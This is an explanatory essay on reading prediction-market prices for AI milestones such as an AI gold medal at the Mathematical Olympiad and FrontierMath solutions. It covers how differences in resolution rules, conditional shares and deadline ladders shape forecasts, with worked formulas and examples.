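Polymarket opened a new market for 2026 with almost the same rule. In June, before the contest, Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* showed Yes trading at 82 cents. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu later announced perfect scores of 42 out of 42, according to an AFP report carried in HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). Xiaohongshu said the organisers had marked its solutions. An investor who privately tested four other models reported that they had also scored 42.

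Orrery's *The market moved* reported a price of 57 cents in late July. By 23 August the price had fallen, but Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* gave three different figures: 15% at the top of the page, 22% in its answers to common questions, and 78.5% for No in its commentary, which implies 21.5% for Yes. The figure at the top is probably the most recent.

The factorisation explains how the price could fall despite good news about AI. The chance that AI would reach gold could not exceed 100%, so a price of 82 cents implied at least an 82% chance that a gold-level result would count. By late July everyone knew that AI could reach gold, so the price reflected only the chance that the result would count, which had fallen to about 15%.

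According to Polymarket's commentary, the doubts arose because there was no official AI contestant. Olympiad entrants must be human students under 20, and the organisers evaluated the AI systems separately. The two named competitions also did little to settle the doubts. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026) reports that this year's AIMO contest awarded over $2.5 million, which suggests that nobody won the $5 million grand prize in that round.

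Traders in June could also have looked to the 2025 market, which had almost the same wording and ended near zero after two gold-level results, so 82 cents looks too high even without hindsight. A price of 15 cents allows for a late winner of the grand prize, or for a decision based on the rule's first sentence. But only about $10,000 had been traded in the market by August, so a few people could have moved any of these prices.

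### How common such mismatches are

In their January 2026 study of prices across exchanges, Gebele and Matthes looked for linked questions among 102,275 events on ten real-money venues, with data up to August 2025. They left out play-money and reputation-based sites such as Manifold and Metaculus. Checking every pair would have taken billions of comparisons, so they narrowed the search in stages.

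The researchers first kept pairs of markets that were on different platforms, in the same subject category and open at overlapping times. They then converted each market's title, description and available rules into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept the 20 nearest neighbours of each market. A language model then compared the rules of the remaining pairs, including their sources, cutoffs and exceptions. It classified two markets as equivalent if they would always resolve the same way, and as a subset pair if one was stricter than the other. In a check against human labels, fewer than 2% of the links it reported were false.

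About 6% of events had a link to another platform. The researchers found 1,501 groups of equivalent markets and 1,645 sets linked by a subset relation, so stricter and looser versions were about as common as true duplicates.

Even in the busiest markets, prices typically differed by 2–4% from the no-arbitrage level after trading costs. The abstract gives this figure for equivalent markets, but the analysis pools equivalent markets, subset pairs and combinations of several outcomes, using the 1,000 relations with the most trading. This matters if the figure is used as a normal error for linked forecasts, because stricter and looser questions should differ in price anyway, and some of the gap between subset pairs may be justified.

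Two other results cover only equivalent pairs. A riskless trade was available nearly always for many pairs and almost never for others. A simulated trader who always chose the pair with the highest annualised return and held it to resolution gained 1,218.66% over 800 days from 15 trades. Neither result measures how often a stricter question costs more than a looser one.

The best-documented example of a subset pair is the 2024 US presidential election. Polymarket resolved its market by media calls of the winner, and Kalshi by who was inaugurated. Before election night, their prices for Donald Trump differed by about 3 cents on average and by up to 7. Gebele and Matthes treat inauguration as the stricter condition, since a candidate might be called the winner and never take office. But they concede in a footnote that the networks could call the race for one candidate and the other could be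 inaugurated. In that case the supposedly riskless pair of contracts would lose everything.

The clearest mismatch they found was between Kalshi's and Polymarket's markets on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket the one at LaGuardia Airport, which often record different temperatures. A high of 90 degrees in the park doesn't guarantee 88 at the airport, so the usual ordering of thresholds fails here too. Both the language model and the human checker missed this difference, which is a good reason to read the resolution sources even when two questions look identical.

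### Comparing two rules

To test a link, look for one possible outcome in which the apparently stricter question, S, resolves Yes and the apparently looser one, L, resolves No. If such an outcome exists, S no longer sets a strict minimum for L, but it may still set an approximate one:

P(L) ≥ P(S) − P(S resolves Yes and L resolves No)

This holds because S can resolve Yes either with L or without it, and the probability that both resolve Yes can't exceed the probability that L does.

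Manifold's published-model market looks stricter than its reported-result market, but it accepted claims until 1 September, while the reported-result market stopped on 20 August. A claim made between those dates could have resolved the published-model market Yes and the reported-result market No. With the published-model market at 12% and a 1% chance of such a late claim, the minimum for the reported-result market would have been 11%, close to the 12% minimum if the deadlines had matched. The correction is much larger when a rule includes a condition such as an open-source requirement. Metaculus's two questions on general AI also have mismatched criteria.

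The table lists the parts of a rule where such outcomes usually turn up.

| What to compare | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who declares the result, and are they still active? | Kalshi relied partly on a committee that one member thought inactive |
| Cutoff | Must the model exist, take the test or have its result reported by the date? | Christiano required a system built before the contest |
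| Who may run the test | Does a company's own marking count, or only an outsider's? | Former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, and official coordinators marked Google's |
| Public access | Must the model be open-source, available to some outsiders or merely described in a paper? | The Grand Challenge required an open-source release before the first day |
| Attempts allowed | Can developers choose the best of several runs, give hints or add software? | The accessible-model market's creator rejected a result obtained with hints |
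| Exceptions | What happens with partial credit, disputes or a cancelled question? | Manifold resolved the cash version of the bettors' market N/A |

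## Estimating the looser question from the stricter one

If the stricter question (S) has a 20% probability of resolving Yes, the looser one (L) could have a probability of 22% or 80%. To choose between such forecasts, a forecaster needs the conditional share, which is the probability that S resolves Yes if L does.

### Dividing by the conditional share

Since S can't happen without L, the share P(S | L) equals P(S) / P(L), and rearranging gives

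P(L) = P(S) / P(S | L)

With S at 20%, the choice of share makes a large difference:

| Conditional share | Probability of L | Chance of L if S fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 75% |

An error in the share changes L most when the share is small. Lowering the share from 0.9 to 0.8 adds about 3 points to L, while lowering it from 0.35 to 0.25 adds 23.

The last column of the table suggests another way to get to L. It can happen with S or without it, so

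P(L) = P(S) + (1 − P(S)) × P(L | not S)

The forecaster assumes that nobody reaches the harder threshold in time and estimates how likely the easier one would still be. It's worth trying both methods because they often give different answers. For example, if S has a 20% chance, a share of 0.9 implies 22% for L, while a 40% chance of L if S doesn't happen implies 52%.

A forecaster who can't decide between two shares shouldn't average them to estimate L. Suppose two theories of AI progress are equally plausible and S has a 20% chance under each, but the share is 0.9 under one and 0.25 under the other. L then has a 22% chance under the first theory and an 80% chance under the second, which average to 51%. Using the average share of 0.575 would give only 35%. That is too low because L is more likely under the theory with the smaller share, so that theory's share should get more weight. The correct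 overall share is 20/51, or about 0.39.

### Where a share can come from

The share of human Olympiad medallists who win gold is a poor estimate of the share for AI. Gold goes to roughly the top 8% of contestants, silver to the next 16% and bronze to the next 24%, according to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI, so about one human medallist in six wins gold. But the AI question is about the best system that any company builds over several years, and a company that gets bronze can return with a better system.

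Past intervals between thresholds are more relevant. Google reached the silver standard in July 2024 and the gold standard a year later, but in 2022 forecasters had no such intervals to use. A forecast of the interval can substitute for them. Manifold's *How many years will pass between AI getting an IMO bronze medal* and a perfect score gave 1% to both happening in the same year, 48% to a one-year gap and 37% to a two-year gap. If the first bronze came in 2024, those probabilities implied about a 49% chance of a perfect score by 2025 and 86% by 2026.

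Near misses are also useful evidence. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points, one short of the 29 required for gold. A score that close suggests that the next system to earn a medal may well earn gold. However, the systems took up to three days on some problems, far over the contest's time limit, so under contest conditions they would have missed gold by more than one point.

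A forecaster can also model the test. The Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In three of the ten contests before 2025, four full solutions were enough for gold, and in the other seven it took five. Suppose an AI is certain to solve the easy problems and has a 60% chance on each medium problem and 20% on each hard one. In the first column below, its results on the problems are independent. In the second, the AI is equally likely to be strong (90% on medium problems, 40% on hard ones) or weak (30% and 0%), which leaves the average chance on each problem unchanged.

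| Result | Independent problems | Strong or weak AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least three solved | 90% | 75% |
| At least four solved | 54% | 51% |
| At least five solved | 15% | 27% |
| Gold | 27% | 34% |
| Share of "at least three" that win gold | 30% | 46% |

The second column is more realistic, since nobody knows how good the next system will be, and a good one will do better on every problem. Treating the problems as independent would make the share too low, so dividing by it would make the estimate for the looser question too high.

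The last option is to ask people to estimate the share. Manifold's *Conditional on AI getting at least bronze on the IMO* did this by following two other markets, one on gold and one on at least bronze. It would resolve Yes if both of those resolved Yes, No if an AI got a medal but not gold, and N/A if no AI got a medal. An N/A resolution cancels the bets and returns the stakes.

The refund is what makes the price a conditional probability. Someone who buys Yes at price c gains 1 − c if S happens, loses c if L happens without S, and otherwise gets the money back. The bet breaks even when

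(1 − c) × P(S) = c × (P(L) − P(S))

which simplifies to c = P(S) / P(L), the conditional share.

### The forecasts of Christiano and Yudkowsky

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. He gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests and "maybe 20%" to an AI winning bronze or silver, though he said he had hardly thought about the 20% figure. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold but did not give a number for lower medals.

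Christiano's 20% can be read in two ways. If he meant "at least bronze", his 8% for gold is 40% of that chance. If he meant only bronze or silver, the chance of at least bronze is 28%, and gold is 29% of it. A later market, Manifold's *Will an AI get bronze or silver on any International Math Olympiad*, had the same ambiguous wording. On 8 January 2025 it stood at 86%, with gold at 82%. Either many traders assumed gold would count, or they expected different AIs to win different medals.

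Either way, Christiano's share is low. He expected an AI's chances to drop quickly as the problems got harder, and wrote that silver or bronze wouldn't surprise him.

The share depends on how someone thinks AI will progress. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about that, so Christiano's share may not apply to Yudkowsky's forecast. Applying it to Yudkowsky's 16% would put the chance of a medal at 40% or 56%. But Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky's forecast was more spread out. If that meant more weight on the high scores, the share would be larger, and a share of 80% would put the chance of a medal at only 20%.

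### Whether the hardest problem is stricter than gold

Christiano gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem and 8% to one winning gold. Neither outcome guarantees the other, because the hardest problem is worth only 7 points and gold usually takes 29 or more. The two forecasts are therefore not another stricter and looser pair with a share of 50%. Commenters disagreed about which outcome was more likely.

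The definition of "hardest" was part of the trouble. Christiano wanted a rule he could fix in advance, so he counted problem 3 as the hardest if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Otherwise, he counted problem 6 as the hardest.

One commenter thought that an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, and offered to bet on it. The organisers choose problems that are hard for people, but some of those are easy for software. For example, a program that can rewrite an expression as a sum of squares can prove Problem 3 from 2005 in one line. The hardest problem might also be nearly a special case of a theorem already in Lean's library.

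Christiano conceded much of this. He put the chance of an inequality of that type appearing in the hardest slot at 2–3% per contest, or perhaps 10% over four contests, and thought a serious effort would solve one about half the time. Assuming somebody makes the effort, that route alone gives a 5% chance, which is more than his 4% for the whole event, but he did not change his forecast.

Another commenter, who had been on the jury of a similar contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, argued that an AI was more than twice as likely to win gold as to solve the hardest problem. Software could probably solve most geometry problems, and some papers have two, worth 14 points. In 2015 the five easiest problems were two in geometry, an easy one in combinatorics and two equations of kinds that suit specialised programs. A narrow system could have scored 35 that year with no hope of solving problem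 6. Christiano agreed that the hardest problem was "quite a bit harder than a gold", and added that four contests gave an AI four chances at an easy paper.

A third commenter asked whether an AI that could solve the hardest problem wouldn't also solve the others. Christiano replied that this was roughly true of people but much less reliable for machines. The commenter then suggested betting on all six problems. That would have been stricter than asking about either gold or the hardest problem, because an AI with full marks would have achieved both.

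Without such a guarantee, dividing by the share isn't enough, and the forecaster needs a conditional probability in each direction:

P(gold) = P(hardest) × P(gold | hardest) / P(hardest | gold)

For example, Christiano's numbers are consistent if the chance of gold is 80% given that the hardest problem is solved, and the chance that the hardest problem is solved is 40% given gold, since 4% × 0.8 / 0.4 = 8%. When the first question really is stricter, P(gold | hardest) is 100% and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

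The definition of "hardest problem" mattered in the 2024 contest. Google DeepMind's AI missed gold but solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. This did not count as solving the hardest problem under Christiano's rule, which picked problem 3 because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as Epoch AI noted. The AI failed problem 3.

### Medal prices in January 2025

By early 2025, forecasters could compare market prices for the two medals. On 19 January, Manifold listed gold at 79% and at least bronze at 87%. The share was therefore 0.79/0.87, or 91%. If AI failed to win gold, the chance that it would still win a lower medal was

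(0.87 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 38%

The second figure is much less precise because it depends on the small gap between the prices. Rounding to the nearest percentage point can move it anywhere from 34% to 42%, while the share only moves between 90% and 92%.

The medal price was below 100% even though Google had already reached the silver standard, probably because its attempt had run over the time limit. The creator of Manifold's bronze-or-silver market declined to count the attempt, writing that it had taken about 15 times the time allowed.

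The conditional market stood at 80% on the same day, well below 91%. If it was tied to these two medal markets, the three prices were inconsistent. A trader could buy one Yes contract on the conditional question for 0.80, one No contract on gold for 0.21, and 0.8 of a Yes contract on at least bronze for 0.696. Together these cost about 1.71 units of Manifold's play money and pay back 1.80 whatever happens.

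| Outcome | Conditional Yes | No on gold | 0.8 of Yes on bronze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| A medal below gold | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| No medal | 0.80 (refund) | 1 | 0 | 1.80 |

I would trust the ratio here over the direct answer, because hardly anyone traded the conditional market. It rose on Manifold from 69% in mid-December to 80% by 8 January, with one additional trader and 500 units of play money. It was still at 80% on 18 April, with no further trading. Over those months, according to Manifold's lists of related markets, gold fell from 82% to 80% and at least bronze rose from 89% to 92%, so the ratio fell from 92% to 87%. Dividing the January gold price by the conditional price would have put at least bronze at 99%, 12 points above its own market.

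### The results of 2025 and 2026

Google's and OpenAI's models each reached gold level in July 2025 with 35 of 42 points, which settled Christiano's forecasts for gold and for the hardest problem. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google's model had kept to the time limit, unlike the company's systems in 2024. Christiano later confirmed that the gold forecast had come true, and Manifold resolved its market Yes. Neither model solved problem 6, the hardest by Christiano's rule, so the event to which he had given a 4% chance did not happen.

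The deadline for Christiano's forecasts had passed by the time Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's systems got full marks in July 2026. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched that score, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%. When an AI won, a reader who had trusted them equally should, on this evidence alone, have come to trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the reader should have favored Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. Christiano later moved this advice to a footnote because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. One commenter would have used a factor of 1.05 instead of 2.

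The outcome counts against the 8% forecast but can't show that 8% was unreasonable, because events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve. Checking whether someone's 8% forecasts are too low requires many such forecasts.

The gold result is even weaker evidence about the share. Given a medal, gold was only 1.14 times as likely with a share of 91% as with a share of 80%. To tell the two apart, a forecaster would need a long list of cases where AI reached the lower threshold, and a count of how many also reached the higher one.

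The difficulty of the exam also matters. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated that low. On a more typical exam, the same models might have missed gold. Problem 6 was rated 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. The models' failure to solve it is therefore weak evidence about whether they could have solved an ordinary hard problem, and Christiano's 4% might have looked much worse after a different exam.

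### Updating when one question resolves

Once one question resolves, the forecaster can use the same numbers to update the other. These are the updates implied by the January 2025 prices:

| News | Effect on the other question |
|---|---|
| Gold resolves Yes | At least bronze rises from 87% to 100% |
| Gold resolves No | At least bronze falls from 87% to 38% |
| At least bronze resolves Yes | Gold rises from 79% to 91% |
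| At least bronze resolves No | Gold falls from 79% to 0% |

A Yes on the looser question (L) raises the probability of the stricter one (S) because it rules out the futures in which both fail. The new probability of S is the old one divided by P(L), so the rise is larger when L was less likely. If the chance of a medal was 87%, a medal would have multiplied the chance of gold by only 1.15. In 2022, Christiano put the chance of a medal at 20%, so a medal would have multiplied his estimate for gold by five, from 8% to 40%.

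This assumes that the forecaster learns only that L resolved Yes. Real news also includes a date, a score and some idea of how the AI did it. The share estimated before the news is an average over all the ways L could have happened. Suppose a first medal is equally likely to come early, leaving a 70% chance of gold by the deadline, or late, leaving a 10% chance. The share is then 40% in advance. Once the medal arrives, the forecaster knows which case applies and should forecast 70% or 10%.

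For example, after Google's silver-level score in 2024, a forecaster still using Christiano's 40% from 2022 could have counted the score as a medal and put gold at 40%. But there was reason to go higher, since the systems had missed gold by one point and had another contest to come, and some reason to go lower, since they had needed days instead of hours. Manifold traders didn't wait for a medal question to resolve, and the market price for an AI gold rose by at least 20 points around the news.

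An old share is most misleading at the last contest before the deadline. If the best AI had scored 20 points in July 2025, enough for a lower medal in many years, the medal question could have resolved Yes. January's 91% would then have been badly wrong, because 20 points was too low for gold and no contest remained.

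## One milestone under several deadlines

A deadline ladder is a set of questions about one event that differ only in their deadlines. Together, their probabilities form a forecast of when the event will happen. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, studied ladders on geopolitical conflicts, including one on Polymarket about whether the US would strike Iran by each of 63 dates in 2026. On 21 February, a week before the strike, three of the contracts stood at 20%, 63% and 75%.

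| Deadline | Price | Chance of a strike since the previous deadline | Share of the 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| 31 March | 63% | 43% | 57% |
| 31 December | 75% | 12% | 16% |

The third column comes from subtracting each price from the next. The remaining 25% is the chance of no strike in 2026. The ladder has no deadline after December, so there is no way to tell how much of that 25% is the chance of a later strike and how much is the chance of no strike at all.

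The last column separates when the strike happens from whether it does. Let F(d) be the probability that the event happens by deadline d, and π the probability that it happens by the last deadline. Then

F(d) = π × G(d)

where G(d) is the probability that the event happens by d if it happens by the last deadline. Here π is 75%, and G is 27% for 28 February. Someone who saw only the February contract might have concluded that traders thought a strike unlikely. In fact they thought it likely, but probably not that soon.

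### Converting one deadline into another

A forecaster often has a probability for one deadline and needs one for another. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, meaning that if the event hasn't happened yet, it has the same chance of happening each month.

Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving within 24 months, and so a 40% chance of not arriving by then. To miss that deadline, it has to not arrive in the first 12 months and then not arrive in the next 12. If each year has the same chance q of passing without the milestone, q² = 0.4, so q = √0.4, or about 63%. The chance that it arrives within 12 months is 1 − √0.4, or about 37%.

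In general, if the chance within t months is p, the chance within s months is

1 − (1 − p)^(s/t)

Halving the 60% chance over two years would give 30% for one year, which is too low. The second year adds less than the first because the event may already have happened by then. The event has a 37% chance of happening in the first year, and the second year adds 37% of the remaining 63%, or 23%, which makes 60%. The formula also works for longer periods and gives an 84% chance within 48 months. For small probabilities, halving is good enough, since 4% over two years is almost exactly 2% over one.

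The conversion fails badly for the Iran ladder. A constant hazard that reaches 75% by 31 December gives only about 3% by 28 February and 15% by 31 March, while the market prices were 20% and 63%. Traders evidently thought that a strike would come soon if it came at all.

With several prices, a forecaster can use a separate hazard between each pair of neighbouring deadlines, as Fan and colleagues do. For example, the prices imply an 80% chance of no strike by 28 February and a 37% chance of none by 31 March. By 14 March, 14 of the 31 days between those dates have passed, so the chance of no strike by then is 0.80 × (0.37/0.80)^(14/31), or 56%, and the chance of a strike is 44%.

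A constant hazard also implies that the event will eventually happen, which may be wrong. One example is FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement, some of the problems may have no solution as stated, although Epoch AI aimed for at least an 80% chance that each was solvable. Suppose a problem has an 80% chance of being solvable, and AI has a 40% chance overall of solving it within a year. A constant hazard would give a 92% chance within five years. If the constant hazard applies only when a solution exists, the chance is 60% within two years and 78% within five, and it never exceeds 80%.

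### When time passes and nothing happens

Each month without the event should lower the forecast for a fixed deadline, unless there is other news. If the event hasn't happened by date s, the new probability for a later deadline d is

(F(d) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

If 28 February had passed without a strike on Iran, the forecast for a strike by 31 March should have fallen from 63% to 54%, and the forecast for one by 31 December from 75% to 69%. The forecast for the later deadline falls less because more of its probability lies after 28 February.

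The price for 28 February fell roughly as it would under a constant hazard. It was near 60% on 30 January, with 29 days to go. At a constant hazard, it would have been 20% with a week left and 3% with a day left. The actual prices were 20% and 7%, and then the strike happened. The price could fall without any news that made a strike less likely, because there was less time left for one.

Unlike a fixed deadline, the deadline in a question about "the next 24 months" moves forward with the calendar. If the hazard is constant, the probability stays at 60% for as long as the event hasn't happened.

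### Which shape fits an AI milestone

AI milestones often don't have a constant hazard. The table below shows four invented forecasts that all start at 60% for a deadline 24 months away, and what each should be after some months without the event or any other news.

| Months passed | Constant hazard | Progress speeds up | Unknown pace | One contest a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
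| 6 | 50% | 58% | 46% | 60% |
| 12 | 37% | 50% | 31% | 37% |
| 18 | 20% | 33% | 15% | 37% |

In the second forecast, the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the time passed. The formula is the same as before except that s/t is squared. This gives only a 20% chance in the first 12 months, so a year without the event is weak evidence against it. This shape suits a benchmark whose record is still far below the threshold but rising. A constant hazard would give too high a probability for early deadlines, and that probability would then fall too fast as time passed without the event.

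The third forecaster doesn't know how fast the field is moving and considers two theories equally plausible. One gives a 90% chance within 24 months and the other 30%, each with a constant hazard. The chance in the first 12 months is 42%, compared with 37% for a single known hazard that gives the same 60% chance over 24 months. If the first year passes without the event, the forecaster should give more weight to the slow theory, and the chance for the next 12 months drops to 31%. A forecaster who is unsure of the pace may also expect it to rise, which would raise the forecast for the second year.

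The last column has a contest in month 11 and another in month 23, each with a 37% chance of success. The forecast shouldn't change for deadlines between contests. For example, a company whose model becomes good enough for Olympiad gold in August has to wait until the following July to show it. The probability can therefore be very different for deadlines of 30 June and 31 July, but it should be nearly the same for 31 August and the following May.

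Contests can also become easier for AI from year to year. Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance of an AI gold at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, but that figure alone doesn't show how he divided the chance among the years. If he thought a gold was equally likely at each contest, the chance was about 2% per contest, and his forecast for the last would still have been about 2% after three contests without a gold. If he put the whole 8% on 2025, his forecast for the last contest would have stayed at 8%.

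Model releases create a similar pattern with less regular dates. Suppose a company will release four models in the 24 months, in months 5, 11, 17 and 23, and each has a 20% chance of reaching the milestone, for a total of about 60%. A deadline at the end of month 10 includes only one release, so its probability is 20%, while the constant hazard gives 32%. If nobody can predict the release dates, a constant hazard may still be a fair summary in advance. Once a company announces a date, the forecaster should move probability towards that date.

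The first problem that AI solved on Epoch's benchmark is some evidence for such bursts. Will Brian and Paul Larson published it as a conjecture in 2019 and failed to prove it in several attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro then solved it. According to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, three other recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved it in five of twelve attempts in follow-up tests. Epoch also tested GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking to find the first model capable of solving it, and these three failed in all twelve of their attempts.

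If all 24 attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of all five successes coming from the newer group would have been only about 2%. Comparisons between single models are much weaker evidence. Opus 4.6 solved the problem once in four attempts, and a model with a 25% success rate would fail four times in a row about a third of the time, so Opus 4.5 may have been nearly as good. Results on one problem also can't show how often progress comes in bursts.

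### What 338 ladders revealed about timing

Fan and colleagues tested how much information real prices carry about whether an event will happen and how much about when. From all Polymarket trades through September 2026, they took the geopolitical conflict markets on whether something would happen by a given date. These made up 338 ladders with 1,551 contracts. On 282 of the ladders, at least two deadlines had recent prices on the same day, which gave 12,573 "ladder-days" (one ladder on one day).

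The prices were nearly always in the right order, with a later deadline priced more than 0.02 below an earlier one on only 0.6% of ladder-days. The researchers removed any violations with isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of prices that never falls as the deadline moves later.

They then scored each ladder-day by the logarithm, in base 2, of the probability it had given to what happened. The event either happens between two particular deadlines or doesn't happen by the last one. Since F is π times G, the logarithm splits exactly into a part for whether and a part for when. With just the three deadlines for Iran in the first table, the strike fell in the first period, so the score was

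log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.27

or −2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9. Most of the loss came from timing. If an event doesn't happen by the last deadline, the timing part is zero.

The researchers measured the information in each part of the forecast by comparing it with a baseline that lacked that information. The baseline for whether the event would happen was how often events in other conflicts had happened over a similar period. The baseline for when it would happen assumed a constant hazard rate that matched the ladder's own last price. In the three-deadline Iran example, the timing baseline would have given the first period 3% and scored −5.0. The market gave that period, which was the correct one, only 20%, but its timing still scored 2.7 bits better than the baseline's.

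On average the advantage was far smaller. Prices gave 0.25 bits of information per ladder-day about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when, so about one eighth of the information concerned timing. Prices reduced the loss in predicting whether the event would happen by 28% (interval 23% to 37%). They reduced the loss in predicting timing by 9% (interval −7% to 26%), so they may have been no better than a constant hazard there. The intervals are wide because the ladders come from only 45 separate storylines, such as the confrontation between the US and Iran.

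The "one eighth" is partly due to the scoring, because two thirds of the ladder-days belonged to events that didn't happen and got a timing score of zero. But even on ladder-days for events that did happen, the timing gain was only 0.11 bits. Almost all of the timing information came from days when the market gave the event at least a 50% chance of happening by the last deadline. When that chance was below 20%, prices were a worse guide to the date than a constant hazard.

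The study also tried a baseline that learned from other conflicts how quickly such events usually happen, using a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard can rise or fall over time. Prices beat this baseline by 18%, a larger margin than over the constant hazard, so the more flexible baseline did worse. The constant hazard is therefore a reasonable starting point, at least for conflicts, when a forecaster has only one price and no particular knowledge of the timing.

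Dates read directly from prices were often wrong by weeks. For 50 events, the researchers looked for the first deadline priced at 50% or more one day before the event. Eight events had no such deadline, and for the other 42 it fell a median of 18 days after the event. Prices could also imply a date that was too early. The contract for a strike on Iran by 31 January reached 78% on 14 January but resolved No.

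Scheduled events were much easier to predict. One day before the first report, the most heavily traded contract stood at 50% or more for 56% of the unscheduled geopolitical events and for all 51 central-bank decisions in the comparison group. This suggests that forecasters should treat an Olympiad, which has a known date, differently from a benchmark record that could fall any day. But traders on central banks had to predict only the decision, and forecasters who know the date of a contest must still predict whether an AI will win it.

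### Reading the whole ladder

A ladder can also give better short-term forecasts than any single contract. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance of an event within seven days, and the nearest suitable deadline is three weeks away. That contract's price includes the chance of the event in the second and third weeks, so it is too high for a seven-day forecast. The forecaster can use the whole ladder to estimate the seven-day probability, assuming a constant hazard between deadlines.

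The event occurred within a week after 494 of the 12,573 ladder-days. When Fan and colleagues set the warning cutoff low enough to catch half of those days, 26.5% of warnings from the whole ladder were right, compared with 21.1% from the single contract. Average precision, which summarises the trade-off between catching events and raising false alarms, was 0.30 for the ladder and 0.25 for the single contract. The interval for that difference was 0.01 to 0.11, so the improvement is probably real but could be tiny.

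The choice between the single contract and the whole ladder matters more at a fixed cutoff of 50%. The single contract caught 43.5% of the events, but only 24.1% of its warnings were right. The ladder caught 18.8% of the events, and 44.5% of its warnings were right. A reader most concerned about missing events might prefer the single contract, but could get the same effect from the ladder by lowering the cutoff.

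Traders' profits can be divided the same way. Someone who bought the 28 February contract at $0.20 made $0.80 when the strike happened. About $0.07 of that came from being right that there would be a strike, and $0.73 from being right about the date. Across all ladders, gains and losses from bets on timing totaled $836 million, and those from bets on whether the events would happen totaled $662 million. Among accounts with timing bets in at least five ladders, an estimated 1.4% to 3.8% had real skill. Adding the recent trades of skilled, large or new accounts to current prices did not improve predictions of events within the next three days.

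None of these ladders was about AI. A strike depends on a few people who may want to hide their plans, while AI companies often publish scores as their models improve. Prices on AI milestones could therefore contain more information about timing, but the study gives no estimate for them.

### A ladder on open mathematics problems

In 2026, Kalshi opened a set of markets on whether AI would solve a FrontierMath open problem by various deadlines. Brian's problem had already been solved, and the rule excluded further solutions to it, so only a solution to a different problem would count. PredictMarketCap (2026) recorded the prices on 27 March.

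| Deadline | Price | Constant hazard through 73% | Chance in this period if still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| Before October | 71% | 58% | 52% |
| Before 2027 | 73% | 73% | 7% |

The first two prices look sensible together. They imply a 40% chance in the roughly three months before July and, if AI hasn't solved a problem by then, a 52% chance in the next three, which fits accelerating progress. The 7% for the last three months is hard to explain. The prices can be right only if AI that had failed until October became much less likely to solve a problem just as newer models were coming out.

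Epoch had also announced plans to add problems, and the chance that AI solves at least one grows with the number available. For example, if each problem independently had a 3% chance of being solved in a given quarter, the chance of at least one solution would be 35% with the 14 problems in the pilot version and 78% with 50. The benchmark grew to 50 problems on 31 July, according to the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page. A forecaster in March could reasonably have given the last deadline a probability well above 73% without changing the forecasts for the other two.

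By 3 June the prices were 35%, 72% and 77%, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI solve another Frontier Math Problem by December 31, 2025?* (2026), whose title has the wrong year. If the only news since March had been that nobody had solved another problem, the March prices would have implied about 14%, 58% and 61%. Either traders had become more optimistic about the pace, or they hadn't allowed for the time that had passed. The second is quite possible, since people had traded only about $21,000 across the three contracts.

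The next solution came within a week, on 9 June, when the mathematician David Roe got Claude Fable 5 to answer a problem he had contributed, on the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers. The benchmark's verifier, a program that checks proposed answers, accepted it. Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂* reported this on 6 July, along with a second accepted answer from GPT-5.5 Pro. It called the answers likely to be correct, but for this problem the verifier's acceptance was not a full proof. Roe and David Turturean then wrote up a full proof, and by 28 July Epoch had marked the problem as solved, according to highlearningrate's newsletter *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline*.

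The solution therefore has at least three possible dates, and Kalshi's first deadline falls between them. The July contract depends on whether an AI "solves" a problem before 1 July, but ClearMarket's copy of the rule lists no source for deciding that. The contract should resolve Yes if the date of the correct answer counts, but No if the AI also needed a proof or Epoch's confirmation by then. The October and year-end contracts should resolve Yes on any of these dates. In August, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with solving another problem, a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which would also have met the later deadlines.

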